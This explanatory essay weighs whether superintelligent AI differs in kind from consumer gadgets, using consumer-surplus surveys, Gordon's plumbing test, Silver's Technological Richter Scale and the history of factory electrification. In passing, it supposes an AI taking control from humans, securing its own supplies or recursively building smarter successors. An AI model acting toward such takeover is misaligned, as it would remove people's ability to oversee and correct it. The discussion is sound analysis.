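# Whether superintelligent AI is comparable in kind to consumer gadgets

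## What the comparison with gadgets claims

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and consumer gadgets are common in public debate about how much AI will matter. A consumer gadget is a device sold to households for a small set of uses fixed by its maker, such as a toaster or a fitness band. Sceptics use the comparison to argue that AI is just another heavily promoted product. Their opponents reply that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field, would differ in kind from such products, so we can learn little about it from the history of phones and toasters. The two sides often argue about different claims, partly because "AI is like a gadget" has several meanings, some of them favourable to AI.

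Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the comparison as a compliment. "We are at the iPhone moment of AI," he told the company's developer conference in March 2023, according to NVIDIA's *GTC Keynote Wrap-Up*. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had been released about four months earlier and already had more than 100 million users. Huang had used the phrase at Berkeley a few weeks before the conference. ETCentric's *Nvidia Chief Suggests ChatGPT Marks an AI Inflection Point* (2023) gave ChatGPT's versatility as the reason, since some people were using it to write code and others to write fiction or plan meals.

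Two years later the essayist Freddie deBoer used the iPhone as an example of an overrated convenience rather than the start of an era. In *The Indoor Plumbing Test*, he compared smartphones and AI with indoor plumbing, judged both minor, and predicted that human life in ten years would be more or less what it is today.

### Impact, nature and forecast

People who compare AI to a gadget may mean that it will change daily life and the economy about as much as a gadget does. They may mean that it is the same sort of thing as a gadget, a tool that sits idle until someone uses it, then does what its maker designed it to do. Or they may be predicting that it will disappoint its promoters, as many heavily advertised gadgets did. None of these claims follows from the others, and it is easy to find people who hold only one.

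On AI's impact, the technology analyst Benedict Evans said in an interview with Farnam Street (*Benedict Evans*) that AI is the biggest thing since the iPhone, but "only" that. He expects a platform shift, a change in the kind of machine or network that the whole industry writes software for, as happened with personal computers, the web and smartphones. He expects companies to build on AI for ten or fifteen years, after which it will be ordinary software. He is not predicting disappointment, since smartphones are among the most successful products ever sold. He also does not fully accept the comparison's claim about AI's nature. In *AI Eats the World*, Evans (2025) noted that people knew the physical limits of what could happen with computers and phones in the next year, but they do not know how much better the current form of AI could get.

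Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape, defends the claim about nature. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported Andreessen's view that AI may be the most powerful technology ever invented but is still just a "technical development" that responds to prompts and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Andreessen also expects AI to bring something close to a material utopia, a view far from the claim about impact. He sees no tension between these positions, because how much a machine changes the world and whether it has goals of its own are separate questions.

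Prospect's column *Escaping the tech hype cycle* uses the comparison as a forecast. It groups several visions of an AI future, including driverless cars and companies in which one person manages many software workers, with the Segway scooter, the Google Glass spectacles and the metaverse, which all arrived to great excitement but found few regular users. Yet the column also says that machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, is transforming virtually every industry, a much larger impact than a gadget has. Its argument needs no premise about what kind of thing AI is, because it rests on investors having money riding on their predictions and on the possibility that the public may not want what technologists want.

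A writer can even forecast disappointment on the grounds that AI is *unlike* a successful device. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, a column from August 2026, contrasts AI with electricity and the smartphone, for which expectations rose as use grew. The columnist argues that AI's promoters promised first and have yet to deliver to most people, but allows that they could still be right in the long run.

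Separating the claims also makes them easier to test. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes a bet deBoer offered in 2026 that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by such measures as unemployment, output, wages and inequality. The bet concerns AI's impact. If deBoer loses, the claim about AI's nature will be unaffected, because machines without goals can still upend an economy, as power looms did. If he wins, the result will be evidence of modest impact within three years, but it will leave open what a later and more capable system would do.

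### The product, the technology and the future system

A second confusion arises because people mean different things by the "AI" they compare with gadgets. The media scholar David Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, complained that since about 2022 the term has covered mundane software, the newest capabilities and things that are still fiction. His example is a newspaper essay by A.J. Jacobs, who tried to live for 48 hours without AI and found it nearly impossible, since machine learning filters spam from email and helps to run the electricity and water supply. Jacobs was right about AI in this broad sense, but Karpf was also right to reply that the two days would have been trivially easy if Jacobs had given up only chatbots and their relatives.

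The comparison with gadgets involves three subjects that need separate names. The first is a product, which people can buy or sign up for, such as ChatGPT, with its price list, screen layout and count of users. The second is the technology behind the product, in this case the large language model, a program that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The same model can power a chatbot, a coding tool and a customer-service line. The third is superintelligence, a possible future system that may or may not be developed from language models.

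In a podcast conversation in August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the present with the years before Apple entered the phone market, when he carried a Palm Treo. Most of the parts that the iPhone needed existed by then, but the product idea was missing. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he thinks AI is in the same position and called this "mostly a product failure". He also said that the smartest models are now about as smart as the smartest people and are about to overtake them. He meant that the technology is ahead of the products and that a more capable system is close, not that AI has flopped. Altman has an obvious interest in people believing his claims about the technology, but his distinction between the technology and its products does not depend on trusting him.

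Mint's *The second coming of the smartphone* cites the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, two overhyped AI devices, as a warning to anyone planning an AI phone. That seems a fair lesson about hardware, but it is poor evidence about language models, which kept spreading through other products. Usage figures have the same limitation. OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, but according to data that Evans (2026) assembled in *AI eats the world*, only about 5 percent of them pay, and at least 80 percent sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. The Business Standard column cites a PwC survey in which 14 percent of workers used generative AI daily and 6 percent used agents. These numbers describe habits, which depend on design, price and custom as well as on what a model can do. The same column, though sceptical, reports that AI has begun to solve mathematical problems that had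 puzzled the world's greatest minds for years. Few households need that ability, and counts of daily users do not measure it.

The agents in that survey are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own actions. With an agent, according to Mint, a phone owner states a goal instead of opening an app. Karpf printed an email signed "Hajin", whose sender claimed to be an AI agent that had until September 26 to make its first sale to a human. The sender offered to cut a short promotional video from Karpf's podcast for $20. Karpf declined because he could not tell the offer from a scam. An agent can be a product or a component of one, and it need not be especially intelligent.

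Narrow AI is competent in one task or domain, such as playing chess or filtering spam. General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including the ability to learn unfamiliar ones. The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1998 described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Stinson quotes the full definition in *Raising an AI Teenager*, and it expressly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition concerns only performance, so it leaves open how such a system would work, whether it would want anything, and whether it would be sold to consumers.

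A claim about a chatbot app may therefore have no bearing on superintelligence. Connecting the two requires a further premise, for example that superintelligence could only come from scaling up current models, and that those models have a ceiling. Stinson argues for something like this. She sees little reason to think that larger datasets or faster processors alone would produce general intelligence, and she points to missing ingredients such as physical and social experience. An argument from the present to the future should take this form, since it concerns the technology rather than an app's popularity. But part of her evidence is now outdated. She wrote when GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was current, and described chatbots as recombining old content without original thought, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results. Her point about physical and social experience does not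 depend on those results.

### Difference in degree and difference in kind

People who reject the comparison usually say that superintelligence would differ from a gadget in kind, not just in degree. This means nothing until someone says what the difference is supposed to affect.

For questions about light, a candle and a star differ only in degree. Both send light out in all directions, and the amount that reaches each square metre at a distance *d* is the power of the source divided by 4π*d*², so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the light. The star is trillions of trillions of times more powerful, but somebody who had only ever measured candles could use the same formula to predict how bright the star would look from twice as far away.

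A candle and a star are fueled in entirely different ways. A candle burns wax with oxygen from the air, so a jar placed over it will put it out, while a star shines by fusing atomic nuclei and needs no air. Anyone who reasoned from candles to the Sun would underestimate its lifetime by a factor of about a million, since a Sun made of coal would burn out within a few thousand years and the real one has been shining for more than four billion. More careful measurements of candles would not have helped, because the inference depended on chemical burning, which does not power the Sun.

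As a working definition, two things differ in kind, relative to a given inference, if one of them lacks a property the inference depends on. Whether superintelligence is comparable in kind to a gadget therefore depends on which conclusion about gadgets someone wants to apply to it.

The comparison supports some conclusions well. Stinson once tried to show a philosophy class an animated film about a superintelligence that takes over the world, but the wifi was so poor that the video kept stopping. She took this to show that even a superintelligence would depend on servers, power grids, software updates and supply chains. Like a phone, it would stop working without electricity and maintenance, at least until it could secure its own supplies. Other conclusions already fail for less intelligent systems. Someone who knows only toasters might infer that nothing happens unless a person presses the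 lever. That inference assumes the machine takes no steps of its own, which is false of any agent that writes to strangers in search of a sale.

The definition also reconciles two of Evans's claims that could seem contradictory. In his slides of May 2026, he places generative AI at the end of a row that begins with mainframe computers, and reminds younger readers that every item in the row once looked totally different from what came before. He also holds that language models, unlike phones, have no known limit for next year. Placing AI in the row supports the inference that most early ideas about the new platform will fail, as they did last time. It doesn't support the inference that next year's version will be a little better than this year's, because that depends on known limits, which Evans says are missing.

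Differences in degree can also add up to a difference in kind. A ball of hydrogen needs about 8 percent of the Sun's mass to sustain the fusion that powers a star, and a lighter ball of the same gas never does. So superintelligence could be "just more software" and still differ in kind from gadgets, if there is a threshold that changes what it can do. Believers in superintelligence propose one. As the journalist Derek Thompson summarises their argument, once AI can write its own code well enough, each model will build a better one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60 percent. Stinson doubts that the process would keep going, because each model would have to be able to write a more capable one, with practical and social skills improving at every step along with the programming. She finds that implausible.

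## How the significance of consumer products is measured

To say that AI will matter about as much as the smartphone, we need a way to measure how much the smartphone matters. People have used at least five measures: the money a product brings in, its effect on workers' hourly output, the sum its users would demand to give it up, the illness and death it prevents, and its effect on who holds power. A product can rank first on one measure and near the bottom on another, so calling AI "the biggest thing since the iPhone" means little until we know which measure the speaker is using.

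### Sales, productivity, survival and power

Sales are the easiest measure to count. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) examined the card payments of 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9 percent of US consumers were paying for a major generative AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. Measured by sales to households, generative AI is a minor product. But sales measure only what sellers manage to charge, so a free product would have no sales even if everybody used it. The economists also expect competition to keep the price of generative AI down, because customers treat the rival services as close substitutes and switch easily.

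Economists more often look at labour productivity, the economy's output divided by the hours people work. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Robert Gordon (2012) calculated that American productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1891 to 1972, as the country adopted electricity, the car and running water. From 1972 to 1996, as computers spread, it grew by 1.4 percent a year. The web raised growth to 2.5 percent until 2004, but it then fell back to 1.3 percent, just before the smartphone took off. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far.

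Productivity statistics, however, leave out unpaid work, so they miss some of Gordon's own best evidence. According to a survey he cites, the average North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water. Because she wasn't paid for this work, measured productivity did not rise when a tap saved her the walk.

The inventions of a century ago did far more for health and survival than recent ones have. Gordon puts American life expectancy at 45 years in 1870 and 79 recently, and argues that clean water, refrigeration and safer food had already begun the improvement before antibiotics arrived. deBoer makes a similar case with infant deaths in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, compared with around 30 in 1950 and a little under 6 now. He tells readers they would not trade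 the EKG, the test that records the heart's electrical activity, for ChatGPT.

This measure has a ceiling, though, because an invention can't save more babies than are dying. The inventions of 1900 to 1950 could save 70 in every 1,000, but no invention today, however powerful, could save more than 6. He anticipates this objection and says it more or less proves his point, since the big gains have already been made. That is true for American infants but not for cancer or dementia, and an invention that cured either disease would still score very highly.

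Power is the hardest of the five to quantify. Nuclear weapons affect which governments can threaten which others, but households don't buy them and they do little for output per hour. Household products can also shift power, on a smaller scale. Gordon writes that no event did more to liberate women than the arrival of running water and indoor plumbing, which he dates to between 1890 and 1930 in American cities.

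Even a single product's significance can vary greatly depending on the measure. Cars sold so well that, according to Gordon, 93 percent of Iowa farmers owned one by 1926. They raised productivity and gave working families a freedom to travel that only the rich had enjoyed. Their effect on survival is mixed. They rid the streets of horse manure and the diseases that came with it, but crashes now kill more than a million people a year worldwide.

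### The plumbing test

Gordon liked to present the comparison to his audiences as a choice between two options. With option A, they keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, but lose everything invented since. With option B, they get everything up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but have to carry their water in and their waste out, and walk to an outhouse at 3 a.m. in the rain. Audiences usually laughed because A was so obviously better, though Gordon admitted in a footnote that he had never put the question to a group of 15-year-olds.

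In 2025, deBoer proposed the indoor plumbing test, in which a person lives for 30 days without a smartphone and then 30 days without plumbing. He points out that the second month would be dangerous as well as unpleasant, since cholera, typhoid and intestinal worms were much harder to avoid before homes had running water. He extends the test to other pairs, such as Zoom and refrigeration, Android Auto and the airbag, and ChatGPT and the bowl.

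The economist Ha-Joon Chang argued in *23 Things They Don't Tell You About Capitalism* (2010) that the washing machine has changed the world more than the internet has. His reasons concern work and power more than comfort. Together with piped water, gas and electricity, household appliances cut the time that housework took, which helped large numbers of women take paid jobs.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly replied that much of the world had already faced Gordon's choice and picked option B. In The Technium's *The Post-Productive Economy*, he described farmers in Yunnan, in south-western China, whose three-storey timbered houses had no running water, toilets or even outhouses. The families all had mobile phones, charged from solar panels, and accounts on the Chinese versions of Twitter and Facebook. Kelly argued that poverty could not explain this, because people who could build such houses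 could have built an outhouse.

Gordon replied to Kelly by letter in January 2013 that phones are cheap, while a toilet is useless until somebody has laid pipes and sewers to the neighbourhood. He added that basic mobile phones existed in 2002 and so belong to option A. He is right about the phones but not about the social networks, which came later. Kelly's outhouse example is a fair reply to the point about toilets, since an outhouse needs no sewer. But it shows only that the farmers put a low value on outhouses, because they had never been able to choose between a flush toilet and a phone at comparable prices.

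The two men were partly talking about different kinds of value. Suppose a household would pay $100 a day for its first bucket of water, $5 for its tenth and a tenth of a cent for its hundredth. A water company that sells all hundred buckets at the price of the last will collect ten cents. The bill reflects marginal value, which is what one more bucket is worth, while the plumbing test concerns total value, which is well over $100. Farmers and investors go by marginal value when deciding what to buy next. Someone can consistently prefer plumbing to the whole of AI and still want the next dollar to go to AI, because in rich countries the pipes are already in the ground. The test is a reasonable way to compare what two inventions have contributed in all, but a poor guide to where the next improvement in life will come from.

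The answer can also change within a few years. Gwern, in *Plumbing vs Internet, Revisited*, remembers Gordon's question as a choice between indoor plumbing and the internet, and dates it to 2000. He agreed with Gordon at the time, because he had spent unpleasant months without plumbing on camping trips, whereas the internet was a place to chat with friends about anime. By 2005 he would probably have chosen the internet, and by 2010 he had no doubt, because shopping, study and work had moved online. His change of mind shows that such a test measures an invention together with everything people have since built on it, though it doesn't refute Gordon's 2012 version, in which people who choose plumbing also keep the internet of 2002. A test in 2000 would have badly underrated the internet, and a test of chatbots in 2025 could underrate them too.

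Neither side makes much of the difference between one person losing a product and everyone losing it. A person who gives up the internet today loses access to jobs, banks and friends who have all moved online, but if everyone gave it up, some of the older arrangements would come back. Losing plumbing is worse when everyone loses it. One family without a toilet in a modern city is uncomfortable but still protected from most epidemics by its neighbours' sewers, while a city without toilets gets cholera. A test on individuals therefore probably overstates the significance of the internet and understates that of sewers.

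Along with the test, deBoer makes a weaker argument, that calling AI the most important invention denies the importance of the transistor, without which there would be no AI. But if an invention could never outrank the things it depends on, plumbing could not outrank metalworking, and fire and stone tools would top every list. The transistor is important partly because it led to things like AI, so praising AI does not diminish the transistor's importance.

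For the question of superintelligence, the test's most serious limit is that it can only rank inventions people already have. People in 1870 could only have guessed what they would demand to give up the car, with no experience to check that forecast against. Someone can also expect AI to transform many jobs and still refuse to give up their toilet, and Gordon himself keeps forecasts separate from such rankings. According to Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A*, a Greek-language article on AI and work, he expects AI to transform or eliminate about a third of American white-collar occupations within five years.

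### What people would demand to give something up

Economists measure how much consumers gain from a product by consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for it and what they do pay. Someone who would have paid $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70 gains $30. When a service is free, its whole value to the user is surplus. Researchers estimate that value by finding the smallest payment for which the user would go without the service, known as their willingness to accept.

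Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked each participant to make one choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum that the researchers varied between $1 and $1,000. To give the choices real consequences, they carried out the choice of one participant in every 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and about $38 in 2017, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that the amount fell.

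The team asked hypothetical questions about whole categories of service and collected nearly 65,000 responses. In a separate exercise, people saw small sets of losses and picked the best and worst of each set. Some of the losses were of specific amounts of salary, so the team could estimate a rough price for the others.

| Given up for a year | Median payment demanded, 2017 | Ranked as bad as losing this much salary |
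|---|---|---|
| Toilets at home | not asked | more than $20,000 |
| The whole internet | not asked | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| All search engines | $17,530 | $500 to $1,000 |
| All email | $8,414 | $500 to $1,000 |
| A smartphone | not asked | $500 to $1,000 |
| All online maps | $3,648 | $10 to $100 |
| All online video | $1,173 | $10 to $100 |
| All online shopping | $842 | $100 to $500 |
| All streamed music | $168 | $10 to $100 |

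The result of the plumbing test is what Gordon and deBoer would expect. People judged losing the toilet to be the worst loss on the list, worse than losing the entire internet, which counts against Gwern's confidence that the matter was settled by 2010. They only imagined a year without toilets and didn't live through one, but the gap between the two losses is large.

The dollar amounts are much less reliable than the ranking of services. Search engines alone came to $17,530 by one method, while the whole internet came to less than $5,000 by the other. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), found the search figure hard to believe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that many people need search for their jobs. They also note that the salary comparison comes closer to what people would pay for a service, which is usually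 less than what they would demand to give it up. The two methods still rank the services fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.91.

Even the order in which products rank depends on who answers. In a European laboratory study, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, far more than for Facebook, because family, friends and classmates all used it to make plans. In the ranking exercise above, WhatsApp came last. Air travel ranked just below breakfast cereal, presumably because many people do not fly in a typical year. Those people would still suffer if planes stopped carrying other passengers, mail and medicines, but a question about their own access does not measure that harm.

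Counting free benefits can make recent gadgets look considerably more significant. Collis, one of the three researchers, estimates in slides that improvements in smartphones, such as better cameras, add 0.63 percentage points a year to American growth once the benefits to users count as output. Added to the 1.3 percent that Gordon found for the years after 2004, this would close more than half of the gap with the 2.3 percent of the earlier era. Gordon, however, wrote in his letter to Kelly that official statistics have always missed the surplus from new goods, including when the car first gave ordinary families a way to leave the city. If economists correct the figures for the smartphone, they should also correct them for the car.

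The same method now gives estimates for generative AI. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one of seven sums between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the share of users who would keep access at each price. The median user would have accepted $11.48. The mean was $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying the mean by 115.3 million users and 12 months gives a surplus of about $172 billion a year. That is many times the $14.2 billion that forecasters expected consumers worldwide to spend on these tools in 2025. An update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. All of the increase came from new users, because the average valuation fell slightly.

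These totals come largely from a minority of users who value the tools very highly, which is why the mean is about eleven times the median. The true mean could be higher still, because 12 percent of respondents turned down even the top offer of $500. It could also be lower, because the choice was hypothetical and the sample may lean towards enthusiasts. About a quarter of respondents had access to a paid subscription, whereas Egan and colleagues found only 2.9 percent of consumers paying. That gap seems too large to be explained by adults who do not use AI and subscriptions that employers buy. An earlier estimate shows the same imbalance between total and median value. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reported that Collis and Brynjolfsson put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, yet in a small survey that December the median user would have given up the tools for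 52 cents a month.

Whether generative AI already matters a great deal depends partly on whom we ask about. The economist Paul Krugman has argued that AI "does nothing" for most Americans. Noah Smith replied in Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, pointing to construction jobs, public revenue and the benefits to consumers. The survey partly supports both views. More than four in ten American adults do not use generative AI, and half of those who do would give it up for a month for about the price of lunch. Its median value to users is roughly that of streamed music in 2017. But in total, users would apparently demand far more to give it up than they pay for it. The median has also risen about twentyfold in fifteen months, if we take the small first survey at face value, so such rankings go out of date quickly.

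### The Technological Richter Scale

The forecaster Nate Silver tried to put all inventions on a single scale, modeled on the one for earthquakes, in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. Each whole number on his Technological Richter Scale stands for ten times the impact of the one below, and inventions become ten times rarer with each step up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's definitions in full in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

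On Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, a 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and a 4 is an invention that somebody pays for. A 5 is a commercial success that matters within its category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos. Inventions in the 6s have effects beyond their field, and Silver puts the Post-it note at 6.0 and the VCR at 6.8 or 6.9. The 7s are among the leading inventions of their decade, with credit cards near the bottom and social media near the top. An 8 is a candidate for technology of the century, like the car, electricity or the internet. Fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press are 9s, and Silver adds nuclear weapons because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. A 10 begins a new epoch for the whole planet, and his example is AI taking over humans' dominant position.

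Because the scale is logarithmic, small differences in score represent large differences in impact. If we place the VCR at 6.85 and the internet at 8, the internet has 10^(8 − 6.85) = 10^1.15, or about 14 times the VCR's impact. A 10 has 10^3.15, or about 1,400 times the VCR's impact. Somebody who expects AI to be another internet therefore disagrees by a factor of about 14 with somebody who expects another VCR, and by a factor of 100 with somebody who expects a 10.

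Silver's scores are judgments, however, and the arithmetic cannot make them more precise. Seismologists can measure an earthquake's magnitude with instruments, but no instrument can measure the VCR's score of 6.85. The factor of ten is also a choice. One step on the earthquake scale means ten times the shaking but about 32 times the energy, and Silver has no equivalent of either quantity. His numbers imply that a thousand inventions as significant as the Post-it note would add up to fire, which seems more like a side effect of the scale than something anybody believes.

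Mowshowitz likes the scale but disputes several of the scores. He thinks credit cards could plausibly be an 8, at least if debit cards count, because easy payment matters so much. Silver puts the blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s, but Mowshowitz gives it a low 6 at best. He compares it with the microwave oven, which Silver rates a 6. Microwaves have saved $4.5 trillion worth of time, according to an estimate he got from the AI model Claude, while all cryptocurrencies together had a market value of about $2 trillion. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is a benefit to users and the second is a price that investors pay. His readers agreed with him in polls, where the blockchain lost heavily to various technologies rated 6 and the microwave lost to those rated 7. His change to the credit card score alone is a difference of up to ten times in significance,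 and disagreements about a technology that does not yet exist are unlikely to be smaller.

Mowshowitz calls the sceptic's scenario for generative AI "only internet big". In this scenario, progress soon stalls and people spend years working out what to do with existing models. He was writing when GPT-4 was the standard, and he imagined the stall coming one generation later. He thought AI would reach 8.0 even without further major improvement, as it became cheaper and people built it into their work, and about 8.5 with the improvements he was confident of. When he asked his followers whether next-generation models would be at least as big as the internet, only 45 percent agreed. He thought substantial progress beyond that point would take AI into the 9s and then almost immediately to a 10, because such systems could build, or help build, something smarter than people.

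A sceptic who says AI will be "only internet big" can expect it to rank with electricity and the car and still reject everything people say about superintelligence. Mowshowitz wishes more sceptics would say so openly. He complains that many of those who tell him AI will turn out fine are really predicting an 8, and have no argument about what would happen at 10.

An 8 and a 10 probably do not belong on the same scale. Silver ranks the lower inventions mostly by usefulness and how far their effects spread, but a 10 need not be useful to anybody. AI would score higher than electricity if it took control from humans and treated them badly, but only 8 if it stayed under human control and did no more than electricity has done. Nuclear weapons already pose this problem, since Silver places them among the 9s for what they could do rather than for any use people get from them.

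Silver could reply that both ends of his scale measure how different the world is because of an invention. A Post-it note changes it a little, and a new dominant species would change it enormously, for better or worse. This definition is coherent and explains why he treats the size of AI's impact separately from whether the impact is good. But it makes the scores even harder to check, because we would have to know what would have happened without the VCR, including how soon somebody else would have built one. It also differs from the other measures, since sales, productivity and willingness to accept all track benefits to people who are free to refuse a product. A household can decide what payment it would want for giving up its phone, but it might not be able to choose whether to give up an AI system with the power that Silver's 10 describes.

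## What makes a technology general-purpose

Nate Silver scored electricity at 8 and the microwave oven at 6, but his scale does not explain the difference. One explanation from economists is that electricity is a general-purpose technology, which means that people use it almost everywhere, it keeps improving, and it leads to many further inventions. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economist Brad DeLong contrasts general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, with "mere gadgets". If AI is a general-purpose technology, it will probably matter far more than a gadget does, regardless of what happens to any particular chatbot.

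Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995. Such a technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it, has room to improve for a long time, and makes research more productive in the industries that use it. They called this last property innovational complementarity. For example, a cheaper microchip cuts the cost of existing electronics and also gives a carmaker a reason to invent electronic brakes. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe these technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999).

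*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) distinguishes two senses of pervasiveness, range of use and variety of use. A computer has both a wide range and a wide variety of uses. A screw has a wide range, because nearly every industry needs screws, but little variety, because it only fastens things together.

The criteria matter most in combination, because they create a feedback loop. Once the carmaker has designed its brakes, it buys chips in quantity. The chipmaker then has more money and more reason to develop a better chip, which makes further inventions worthwhile for carmakers and other chip users. Sometimes the technology also helps to improve itself. For example, engineers use computers to develop the chips for better computers, as Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey note in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. But the loop can stall, because the chipmaker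 may not want to develop a chip that no product needs yet, while the carmaker waits to see which chips will exist. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, cite this waiting as one reason follow-on inventions can be slow to arrive.

### How electric motors changed the factory

The best-known example of such a delay is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) used it to explain why the spread of computers in the 1980s wasn't showing up in productivity figures. He suggested that people in 1900 could have made the same observation about the dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electric current. In 1899, 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares reached half about two decades later.

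In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, and through holes in the floors to other storeys. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reports that the whole system turned all day however few machines were in use, and that a broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory. Turning the shafts used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

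The earliest factory motors simply replaced the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Engineers then developed group drive, in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, an early example, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. The last step was unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

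Manufacturers first bought motors to save energy, but the savings turned out to be a minor benefit. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up at most 3 percent of production costs, so total costs fell by at most about 0.75 percent. Yet factories that went electric often reported 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. With unit drive, they could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft, and cranes could travel overhead where belts had been in the way. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

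Several things held this back for decades. It rarely paid to scrap a serviceable factory for a better layout. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Electricity also remained expensive until regional power companies' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–1917. When firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, they could design them around the motor. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

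The effect on productivity was large. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright take this breadth as a sign of a common cause, since unrelated inventions would have produced scattered gains.

They do not give electricity all the credit, however. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War and Congress kept it from resuming, which helped to push real hourly wages 50 to 70 percent above their level of a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, workers changed jobs less often, and the new factories made better use of experienced staff. The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on circumstances particular to the United States, which makes it a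 poor guide to how long AI will take. The delay from reorganising work still applies in full, but the delay from building power stations and stringing wires has only a partial equivalent today, because a company can get AI software over the internet in an afternoon.

### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, sorts inventions into three classes by how long they keep productivity growing. The classes are named after the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope.

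Cheap light bulbs let people work more safely and see what they were doing. Output per hour rose as the bulbs spread, but once every workplace had them, they raised it no further. A general-purpose technology, such as the dynamo, brings a series of such gains as firms find new uses for it. An invention of a method of invention, such as the compound microscope, makes research itself more productive. Other inventions of this kind include DNA sequencing, the printing press and the corporate laboratory, so the "method" can be an instrument, a means of communication or a way of organising people. The hybridisation of corn is another example, because breeders could use the technique to produce new varieties for one region after another.

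Suppose a light bulb raises output per hour by 2 percent as it spreads over ten years. The bulb adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth during those ten years and nothing afterward. If a general-purpose technology yields a new application of the same size every five years, two will usually be spreading at once, so the technology adds about 0.4 points a year for as long as new applications keep coming. Now suppose that after ten years, a better research method makes new applications arrive every two and a half years. The technology's contribution then climbs to about 0.8 points a year, because four applications are eventually spreading at once.

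| Points added to annual productivity growth | Years 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single light bulb | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new application every five years | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with a better research method from year 11 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

In the long run, the added growth equals the size of each application divided by the number of years between applications: 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. If applications took twenty years to spread instead of ten, each would add only 0.1 points a year, but four would overlap and the total would still be 0.4. Slow adoption therefore delays the gains from a general-purpose technology but doesn't lower the eventual growth rate.

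After 2004, American productivity grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the 2.3 percent that Robert Gordon calculated for 1891 to 1972. Closing that gap would take a new invention every two years that raised output per hour by 2 percent. A country can have many popular gadgets and still fall short of that, because most raise output per hour by far less than 2 percent, if at all.

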